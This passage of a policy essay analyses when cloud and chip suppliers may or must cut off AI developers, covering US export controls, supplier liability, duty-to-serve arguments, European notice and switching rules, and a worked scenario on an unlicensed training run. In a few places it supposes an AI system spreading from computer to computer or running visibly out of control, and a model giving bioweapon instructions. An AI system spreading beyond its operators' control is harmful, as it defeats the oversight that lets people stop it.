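Suppose an operator makes $200 million a year and would lose all of it if the United States barred it from buying chips. A start-up that rents 100 chips brings in $300,000 in profit. The order is far below the threshold, but the operator fears a 0.2% chance that the start-up is one of several fronts for a larger Chinese developer and that the bureau will blame the operator.

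0.2% × $200,000,000 = $400,000

The operator is better off refusing the small customer, whereas a customer that brought in $30 million would justify paying for a good lawyer and a licence application. These numbers are invented, but they show how a threshold meant to protect small customers could fail to do so. The threshold works only if operators trust the bureau not to punish them for an honest mistake.

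The early evidence is not enough to tell whether this is happening. *SemiAnalysis* (2026), AIAIAI.FYI's summary of work by the chip research firm of that name, reports that the firm had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled within three weeks of the rule coming out. That is a large total, but it could include large Chinese training clusters, which the rule was meant to stop, deals that will go ahead once a licence arrives, and business from harmless customers whom frightened operators turned away. Only the last of these would be evidence of over-inclusion.

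Licence statistics won't show that group either, because an operator doesn't apply for a licence for a customer it has refused. Researchers would need the operators' records of rental requests, showing the size of each order, the country of the customer's ultimate parent, any minority Chinese owners and whether the operator accepted. The most useful records would be of requests that need no licence, such as those for recommendation systems or for fewer than 750 chips.

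They could then compare Chinese customers with similar ones from elsewhere, as Borchert and colleagues did with exporters whose banks had lost correspondent banks. Suppose operators accepted 80% of small orders from Chinese-owned companies before the rule and 40% afterwards, while the share for similar Korean-owned companies fell from 80% to 75%. The extra fall of 35 points would be good evidence that operators were refusing customers the rule allows them to serve. The bureau could collect this information from the largest operators, and would learn much more by asking before the February deadline, while operators still remember why they refused customers.

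### Bills in Congress

Congress may still change who has to check customers and how. A bill by Representative Michael Lawler, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to remote access. A law would be harder to reverse than the November rule, which the next administration could withdraw as easily as this one withdrew the diffusion rule.

The proposed Cloud Security Act would rely on voluntary reports instead. This would give operators less reason to drop harmless customers, because nobody would punish them for missing a bad one. It would also probably produce few reports about the customers that matter most. An operator that reports its biggest customer may lose that customer's rent, a risk its competitors can avoid by not reporting. American banks largely ignored even compulsory reporting until the government began to fine them.

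Companies sometimes act without an order, especially once officials start asking questions. The Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed in May 2025, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, according to a government statement quoted by ABC News. That was 17 months before the November rule. But the listing did not recover the large number of chips Nvidia had already sold to Megaspeed.

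### An order sent straight to the developer

The US government can also restrict AI developers directly, without going through their suppliers. In June 2026 it sent an export directive to Anthropic, and Anthropic disabled new models.

An order of that kind avoids most of the difficulties in the Johor example. The government knows who the developer is, so nobody has to trace its owners through the Cayman Islands. The government can name a particular model, whereas a cloud company might have to switch off everything the customer runs. The developer knows who gave the order and whom to argue with. Other customers are unaffected, because the order gives cloud companies no reason to wonder which customer might be targeted next.

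Anthropic was also unlikely to be able to ignore a US government order, because its head office, most of its staff and much of its money are in the United States. For such a developer, a duty on the cloud company would be useful mainly as a backup, in case the developer refused to obey or secretly kept a forbidden model running.

A supplier's duty adds the most to a government's existing powers when the government cannot reach the developer directly. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, so a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to stop training a model would probably achieve nothing. A data centre in Johor is also outside the United States, but it needs American chips and will need more next year. If DeepSeek wants to rent from that data centre, the US government can reach DeepSeek through the data centre's operator.

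Even then, the rule matters only to the extent that the developer depends on that supplier. AIAIAI.FYI reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. At Colossus 1's ratio of chips to power, that would be roughly a million chips. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to respond to the rule by training models at home and running them abroad. This would be much harder for a small developer with no chips of its own than for Alibaba.

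## When a supplier should be allowed or required to cut off a developer

Under the November export rule, the US government decides which AI developers a data centre may serve. Amazon decided for itself to drop Parler, and Hegseth tried to decide for Anthropic's suppliers without the legal power to do so. Lawyers have long disagreed about which arrangement is right, though mostly in arguments about websites. Some would let a supplier refuse anyone, some would require it to refuse customers it knows are causing harm, and some would require it to serve everyone who obeys the law. Others would let it cut off a customer only when a public authority orders it to and gives reasons.

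### Freedom to refuse

American law lets cloud companies turn away customers without giving a reason, much as it lets a plumber turn down a job. Bhagwat (2025), in *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers*, defends this freedom for social media companies. Bhagwat argues that requiring platforms to host every lawful post would be a mistake, despite the idea's appeal, partly because the Supreme Court has recognised their editorial rights.

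Cloud companies such as Amazon do not edit the models their customers train, so they have to defend their freedom to refuse customers with the simpler argument that nobody should have to do business against their will. That freedom could be useful if a developer planned something reckless but legal, because a supplier's refusal might be the only thing to slow it down.

A customer turned down by one plumber can call another, but a developer cut off by a major cloud company has few alternatives because three companies dominate the market. All three also compete with developers they supply. Even Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group that opposes making social networks carry every viewpoint, thinks dominant platforms should not be able to shut out their competitors.

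### Responsibility for harm

A shopkeeper who sells petrol to a man who has just threatened to burn down a house shares some of the blame for the fire. Sitaraman, in *Deplatforming* (2023), finds a similar principle in judge-made common law. Innkeepers and carriers had to protect their guests and passengers, and courts found some negligent for not removing a person likely to injure others. Sitaraman argues that technology platforms may have similar duties.

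Companies have sometimes accepted this responsibility without a law requiring it. In *Chokepoints* (2016), Natasha Tusikov describes how governments pressed companies such as Google and PayPal into informal agreements to act against sellers of counterfeit goods. She warns that such agreements largely escape public scrutiny.

It is hard to say when a supplier knows enough to be responsible. The internet provider Cox received notice of more than 160,000 apparent copyright violations by its subscribers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Cox warned some subscribers and suspended others, but music companies sued it for not doing more. In March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* explains that knowledge alone does not make a provider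 liable. The copyright owner has to show that the provider encouraged the violations or tailored its service to them, and renting out general-purpose chips doesn't meet either condition.

The ruling concerns copyright, so a court might treat a supplier differently if a customer's AI helped kill people. Congress could also create a new duty for suppliers. But if accusations counted as knowledge, a competitor could get a developer cut off by sending enough accusations to the developer's cloud company.

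### A duty to serve every lawful customer

The constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin takes nearly the opposite position in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How to Regulate and Not Regulate Social Media*. Balkin would require payment companies to serve everyone except customers who use the service for something illegal, and would bar basic internet services such as broadband from discriminating at all. He argues that these companies are badly suited to judging what people publish, so their decisions would be "arbitrary and ad hoc".

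A duty to serve would also protect suppliers from pressure. Balkin's *Free Speech Is a Triangle* places governments, infrastructure companies and speakers at the three corners, so the companies face demands from both governments and speakers. If the law required the companies to serve every lawful customer, they could answer demands to cut one off by saying they had no choice, as Amazon and Nvidia could have told Hegseth.

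*From Private Bads to Public Goods* goes further and argues for regulating Facebook, Google and Amazon as public utilities. Utilities and common carriers, such as railways, have traditionally had to serve the public on equal terms, but Sitaraman shows that this duty always had exceptions. A carrier could refuse thieves, belligerent drunks, people who didn't pay, and anyone it had no room for, but not people whose politics or religion it objected to, or whom it just disliked. In an 1880 case, a judge said a railway had to carry "good, bad, and indifferent" passengers as long as they behaved.

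A strict duty to serve every lawful customer has a weakness when applied to AI. The United States does not license frontier models, so a reckless developer may be breaking no law, and a cloud company would have to keep supplying it even if the developer's own safety staff had resigned in alarm.

The duty also suits small customers better than large ones. In the nineteenth century, the Supreme Court held that railways did not have to carry parcel companies, because they needed special arrangements, often extra space on trains or whole carriages to themselves. A developer that wants an entire data centre is in a similar position, whereas a start-up renting 100 chips at the advertised price is more like an ordinary passenger. A supplier could also get around the duty by quoting an absurdly high price, so governments that imposed it usually regulated prices too.

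### Waiting for a public authority

In the 2015 Manila Principles, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and other digital-rights groups took a fourth position, that nobody should require an online intermediary to restrict content without an order from an independent court. If applied to AI, this rule would leave judgements about dangerous models to courts, which can test the evidence and have to explain their findings.

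Britain already uses court orders of this kind against websites. Under the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, hosts and other suppliers stop serving a website that breaks its safety duties. It can seek an interim order when the likely harm is too serious to wait for proof of the breach. Ofcom can also ask for an order blocking access to the site, but only if withdrawing suppliers' services has failed or would probably not be enough. In a 2026 explanation of its fines, Ofcom wrote that it can seek these measures only in the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, and that neither it nor the courts can use them to shut down a website worldwide.

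Open Rights Group's *Access denied* objects that such an order targets suppliers like Amazon and Cloudflare instead of the service at fault. That is a good reason to order the service to change first, but it does not address the case where a company abroad ignores that order.

A more serious problem is that the authority may be slow or wrong. Hegseth was a public official, so an official's signature is not enough. The order needs a legal basis, and a judge has to be able to stop it. If an AI system is spreading from computer to computer, a cloud company should not have to leave it running while waiting for a hearing.

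### Existing rules on notice, reasons and switching

Several European rules already protect customers when a supplier cuts them off or they want to leave, though none was written for AI developers.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What the supplier must do | Main gap for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment rules, from 28 April 2026 | Customers with new, open-ended payment contracts | Give 90 days' notice, specific reasons and a way to complain | Cloud contracts |
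| EU Digital Services Act | Customers of hosting companies | Give reasons for a restriction | Advance notice |
| EU basic bank account | Consumers living legally in the EU | Open an account, with few exceptions | All companies |
| EU Data Act | Cloud customers in the EU that want to leave | Help them move and keep the service running | Customers that the supplier cuts off |

Under Britain's *Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*, a provider's reasons for ending a contract must be "sufficiently detailed and specific" for the customer to understand the decision. The notice period is still two months for contracts signed before 28 April 2026. The rules cover online payment processors as well as banks, according to DLA Piper's *Terminating payment services* (2025).

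Such a rule would have helped Civitai, though perhaps not enough. Ninety days' notice, counted from Civitai's announcement on 20 May 2025, would have kept card payments going until 18 August, about two months before it found a replacement.

The processor might also have been exempt from the rule. A payment company need not give notice if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody is using its service in connection with a serious crime. The same applies if it reasonably believes that a merchant's dealings with customers probably involve an offence and that payments passed through its service. If a customer harasses the company's staff or gave false information when signing up, the company can give shorter notice but must still give reasons. A legal duty to keep a money-laundering report secret overrides the duty to give reasons.

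A large AI developer would get less protection from these rules than a small shop would. British payment law has long let larger businesses waive such protections, and the new rules do not seem to change that. The Financial Ombudsman Service also hears complaints only from consumers and smaller businesses.

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to cloud computing, because its definition of hosting includes cloud storage and web hosting. If a host restricts a customer because the customer's content is illegal or breaks its terms, it has to tell the customer the facts and the rule behind the decision, whether software helped make it, and how to challenge it. The host can send this statement when it cuts off the service. Only online platforms, which spread users' content to the public, have to run an internal appeals process, and small platforms are exempt. A host could also argue that the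 duty to give reasons doesn't apply to a training run that is merely too large, because the duty depends on the customer's content.

The EU's basic bank account gives consumers much stronger protection. A bank that offers these accounts has to accept any consumer living legally in the EU, unless that would break money laundering rules or another listed exception applies. It can close the account only for a few reasons, such as deliberate illegal use or two years without a transaction. France also gives companies based there a right to an account, and its central bank picks a bank that must serve them. A government could do something similar for a small AI developer that every cloud company had refused, but it could not find 60,000 spare chips for a large one.

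The EU's Data Act makes cloud companies help customers leave. A supplier can require at most two months' notice. The customer then normally has 30 days to move, during which the old supplier has to keep the service running. If 30 days is technically impossible, the supplier can propose up to seven months. The customer can extend the period once, and afterwards has at least 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may not charge for the move.

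A frontier developer's cost of leaving a cloud provider comes mostly from its contract. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* notes that it is still unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or can only move its data. Free data transfers would do little to help a developer that still owed Amazon $100 billion.

The EU is revising the Data Act, but KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027. One proposal would exempt older contracts for custom-made services from most of the Act's rules on switching providers. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, the exemption would not include infrastructure as a service, so the rules would still cover rented computing power.

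### Rules for cutting off an AI developer

Governments could combine parts of these rules. A supplier would normally need an order from a public authority to restrict a developer on the grounds that its AI was dangerous. The supplier could still end a contract for other reasons, but not because of the developer's politics or to help its own AI business.

The legal trigger for a cutoff should be something a supplier can check, such as whether a developer has a licence for a training run above a stated size, rather than whether its model is "harmful". Until the United States has such licences, suppliers could write other checkable conditions into their contracts. For example, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety plans, so a supplier could make publication a condition of service. The supplier could confirm that the developer had published a plan, but not that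 the plan was adequate.

Sitaraman describes an argument by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek that social media companies handle too many posts to rely on individual appeals. Douek prefers general rules, even if they wrongly catch some posts. General rules make sense for a cloud company whose software screens thousands of small accounts for stolen credit cards. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so each can have a proper hearing.

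A supplier should also begin with the mildest measure likely to work. It could ask for proof of a licence, then decline new orders, then stop one task, and terminate the account only if those steps failed. Declining new orders is a good early step because it takes nothing away from the developer's existing users. Most American states similarly make electricity companies offer customers an instalment plan before disconnecting them.

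Ninety days seems a reasonable minimum notice for a supplier to end a contract, although one that provides half a developer's computing power should probably give a year. Standard cloud terms often allow far less notice. Immediate suspension would be justified if a customer was attacking the supplier's systems or an AI system was visibly out of control. The supplier should then have to justify the suspension to an independent judge or arbitrator within days.

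Restrictions should also have an end. Sitaraman notes that people mistakenly banned by banks or airlines find it extremely hard to regain access. A suspension could expire unless a judge renewed it, or end once the developer obtained its licence. In doubtful cases, the supplier could restore service but monitor it more closely for a time.

Suppliers need protection from liability when they act in good faith, whether they serve a customer or refuse it. Fining them for wrongful refusals as well as wrongful service would not be enough. In the earlier banking example, the correspondent expected to lose $80,000 a year on each small respondent, mostly because of possible penalties. A heavy fine for dropping harmless respondents might force it to keep them at a loss or leave the business. If the law removed the penalty for banks that had done the required checks, the correspondent would willingly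 keep its small respondents. The drawback is that it would also keep the ten launderers until somebody identified them.

American investigators may want a bank to keep a suspicious customer's account open so that they can watch it. Since 2021, American law has given a bank that does so at their written request some protection from liability. A regulator could give a cloud company a similar letter if cutting off a developer would do more harm than good.

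Outsiders would need published figures to judge how often suppliers make mistakes. Suppose a cloud company suspends 400 accounts in a year, 100 customers appeal and 60 win. At least 15% of the suspensions were wrong, and the share could be much higher because most customers never appealed. The company should also report how many new customers it refused. For frontier developers, figures would add little, so the regulator should publish the order and the reasons for it, leaving out any trade secrets.

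A supplier that competes with a developer should not decide alone whether to cut it off, because the supplier's safety concerns may be an excuse. In a 1922 case that Sitaraman describes, a pipeline company accepted only large batches of oil, claiming that small ones would contaminate larger ones. The company had the same owners as the biggest oil shipper. Federal regulators examined the technical claim and rejected it. If Google wanted to cut off Anthropic over safety, a reviewer with no stake in either company should likewise examine the evidence first.

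### A training run without a licence

Suppose the United States has passed a licensing law, and a regulator finds that a developer is training a new model without a licence on 60,000 chips rented from a cloud company. The training run is on day 60 of 90. The developer rents another 20,000 chips from the same company to run its existing, licensed model, which 300 hospitals use to check prescriptions. The regulator asks the cloud company to act within 48 hours.

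The cloud company should first ask for a written order. With only a phone call, the company would have to guess what the law required, and the developer would have no order to challenge. The order should specify the breach, the evidence and the training run, and a judge should confirm it before the 48 hours end.

The cloud provider then has to identify which machines to cut off. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell training from ordinary use, but it would be much safer to require large developers to keep training and public services in separate accounts from the start.

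By Wednesday the cloud company should pause the training run, even if the developer has appealed. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they can usually resume after a pause with little lost work. The main cost is rent for idle chips. At an assumed $3 an hour for each chip, that comes to:

60,000 × 24 × $3 = $4.32 million a day

If the hearing took place a week later, the total would be about $30 million. If the regulator was wrong, perhaps because the licence was in a subsidiary's name, the government could repay that money. It could not fully compensate the developer for losing a week to competitors, but the developer would still have its model.

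Waiting for the hearing would be riskier. A week's delay might not matter on day 60, when the run has a month left, but on day 85 the developer would finish before anyone had ruled and could copy the finished model to another company's machines. The order should therefore also forbid the developer to move the half-trained model, and the regulator should warn other large cloud companies, since antitrust law might stop them from warning each other.

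The hospitals' service should stay on. The regulator has found nothing wrong with the model they use, and switching it off could hurt patients immediately. Suppose the hospitals check 50,000 prescriptions a day with it, and it catches one serious error in every 5,000 prescriptions that staff would otherwise miss. Without it, ten patients a day would be exposed to a serious error, and compensation could not undo the harm. Restoring the service could also take time. Google reversed its suspension of Railway within minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours.

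Leaving the service on weakens the pressure on the developer, because the developer keeps earning money from its customers. The regulator can deal with that through fines. The developer might also quietly move some training onto the 20,000 chips that serve hospitals, so the cloud company should watch for changes in how the developer uses them.

The answer would be different if the danger came from the deployed model itself. Suppose the regulator found that the model gave useful instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer could close public access within hours and keep a restricted version running for hospitals, because it can tell its customers apart. The cloud company might have to cut off all of them. The regulator should therefore send its first order to the developer, and turn to the cloud company only if the developer refuses.

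Even then, hospitals would need time to move to another model, much as the Data Act gives departing cloud customers a transition period. But if the system was spreading out of control, the cloud company should switch it off at once, and hospitals would go back to checking prescriptions by hand, which they can do safely only if they have practised it. The hospitals have no contract with the cloud company, which may not know that they depend on it. The regulator should therefore collect a list of essential users when it licenses the model, because forty-eight hours is too short a time to find them.
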